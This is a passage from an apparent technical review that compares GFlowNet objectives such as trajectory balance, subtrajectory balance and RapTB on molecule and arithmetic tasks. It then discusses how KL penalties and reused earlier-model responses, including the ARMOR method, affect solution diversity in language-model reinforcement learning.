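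Subtrajectory balance, which works well on grids, failed here in a different way. Its loss compares the probability of stopping at the two ends of each stretch, so lowering all the stopping probabilities together leaves the comparison unchanged. The model learned almost never to stop, and with the reward-favouring buffer only 23% of its expressions were correct.

When completing partial molecules with up to ten tokens, trajectory balance averaged 3.1 tokens per completion, while RapTB with the varied buffer averaged 7.4 and raised the average quality score from 0.72 to 0.84. PPO produced essentially one molecule. When Wang and colleagues raised the limit to 15 tokens, 1.3% of completions from trajectory balance were longer than ten tokens, compared with 70% from their full method. The model trained with the full method therefore no longer avoids long molecules, but it may not produce them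 in the right proportion, because the correct share is unknown.

The arithmetic task does allow a comparison with the target, but RapTB's advantage is less clear on it. With the varied buffer, RapTB found twice as many solutions as trajectory balance, but its forward KL was worse (0.62 against 0.44). These figures seem to exclude incorrect expressions. Subtrajectory balance scored 0.29 although only 6% of its expressions were correct, and a forward KL over all its output would be at least log(1/0.06), or 2.8.

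### Fresh responses and responses from elsewhere

The case for on-policy data is strongest when the alternative is data from an older copy of the same model. The older copy produces roughly the same range of responses as the current one, so reusing its responses saves time but adds little coverage, and it makes the updates noisier. Shah and colleagues found that a KL penalty can stabilise training on these older responses.

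Responses that the current model has stopped producing are more useful. Huang and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter maths model until its accuracy on a competition it hadn't trained on began to fall, then resumed training from the best checkpoint with a KL penalty towards it. The penalty only delayed the decline when its weight β was between 0.001 and 0.1, and at β = 1 accuracy neither fell nor improved. A larger β greatly reduced the reverse KL from the best checkpoint but had much less effect on the forward KL, which suggests that the model was losing solutions it could once produce.

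*ARMOR* replaces the penalty with one correct response from the best earlier version of the model, added to each group of responses. Training treats the group as if it came from a mixture of the current model and that earlier version. With this change, accuracy kept improving instead of declining. Adding wrong responses instead pushed the model away from the earlier version and made training less stable.

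In the example with two answers, once A is 640 times as likely as B, only about one in 80 groups of eight of the model's own responses includes B. The original model gives B in one of every 16 correct responses, so adding one of its correct responses to each group makes B appear about six times as often. This doesn't help if the original model never produced B either.
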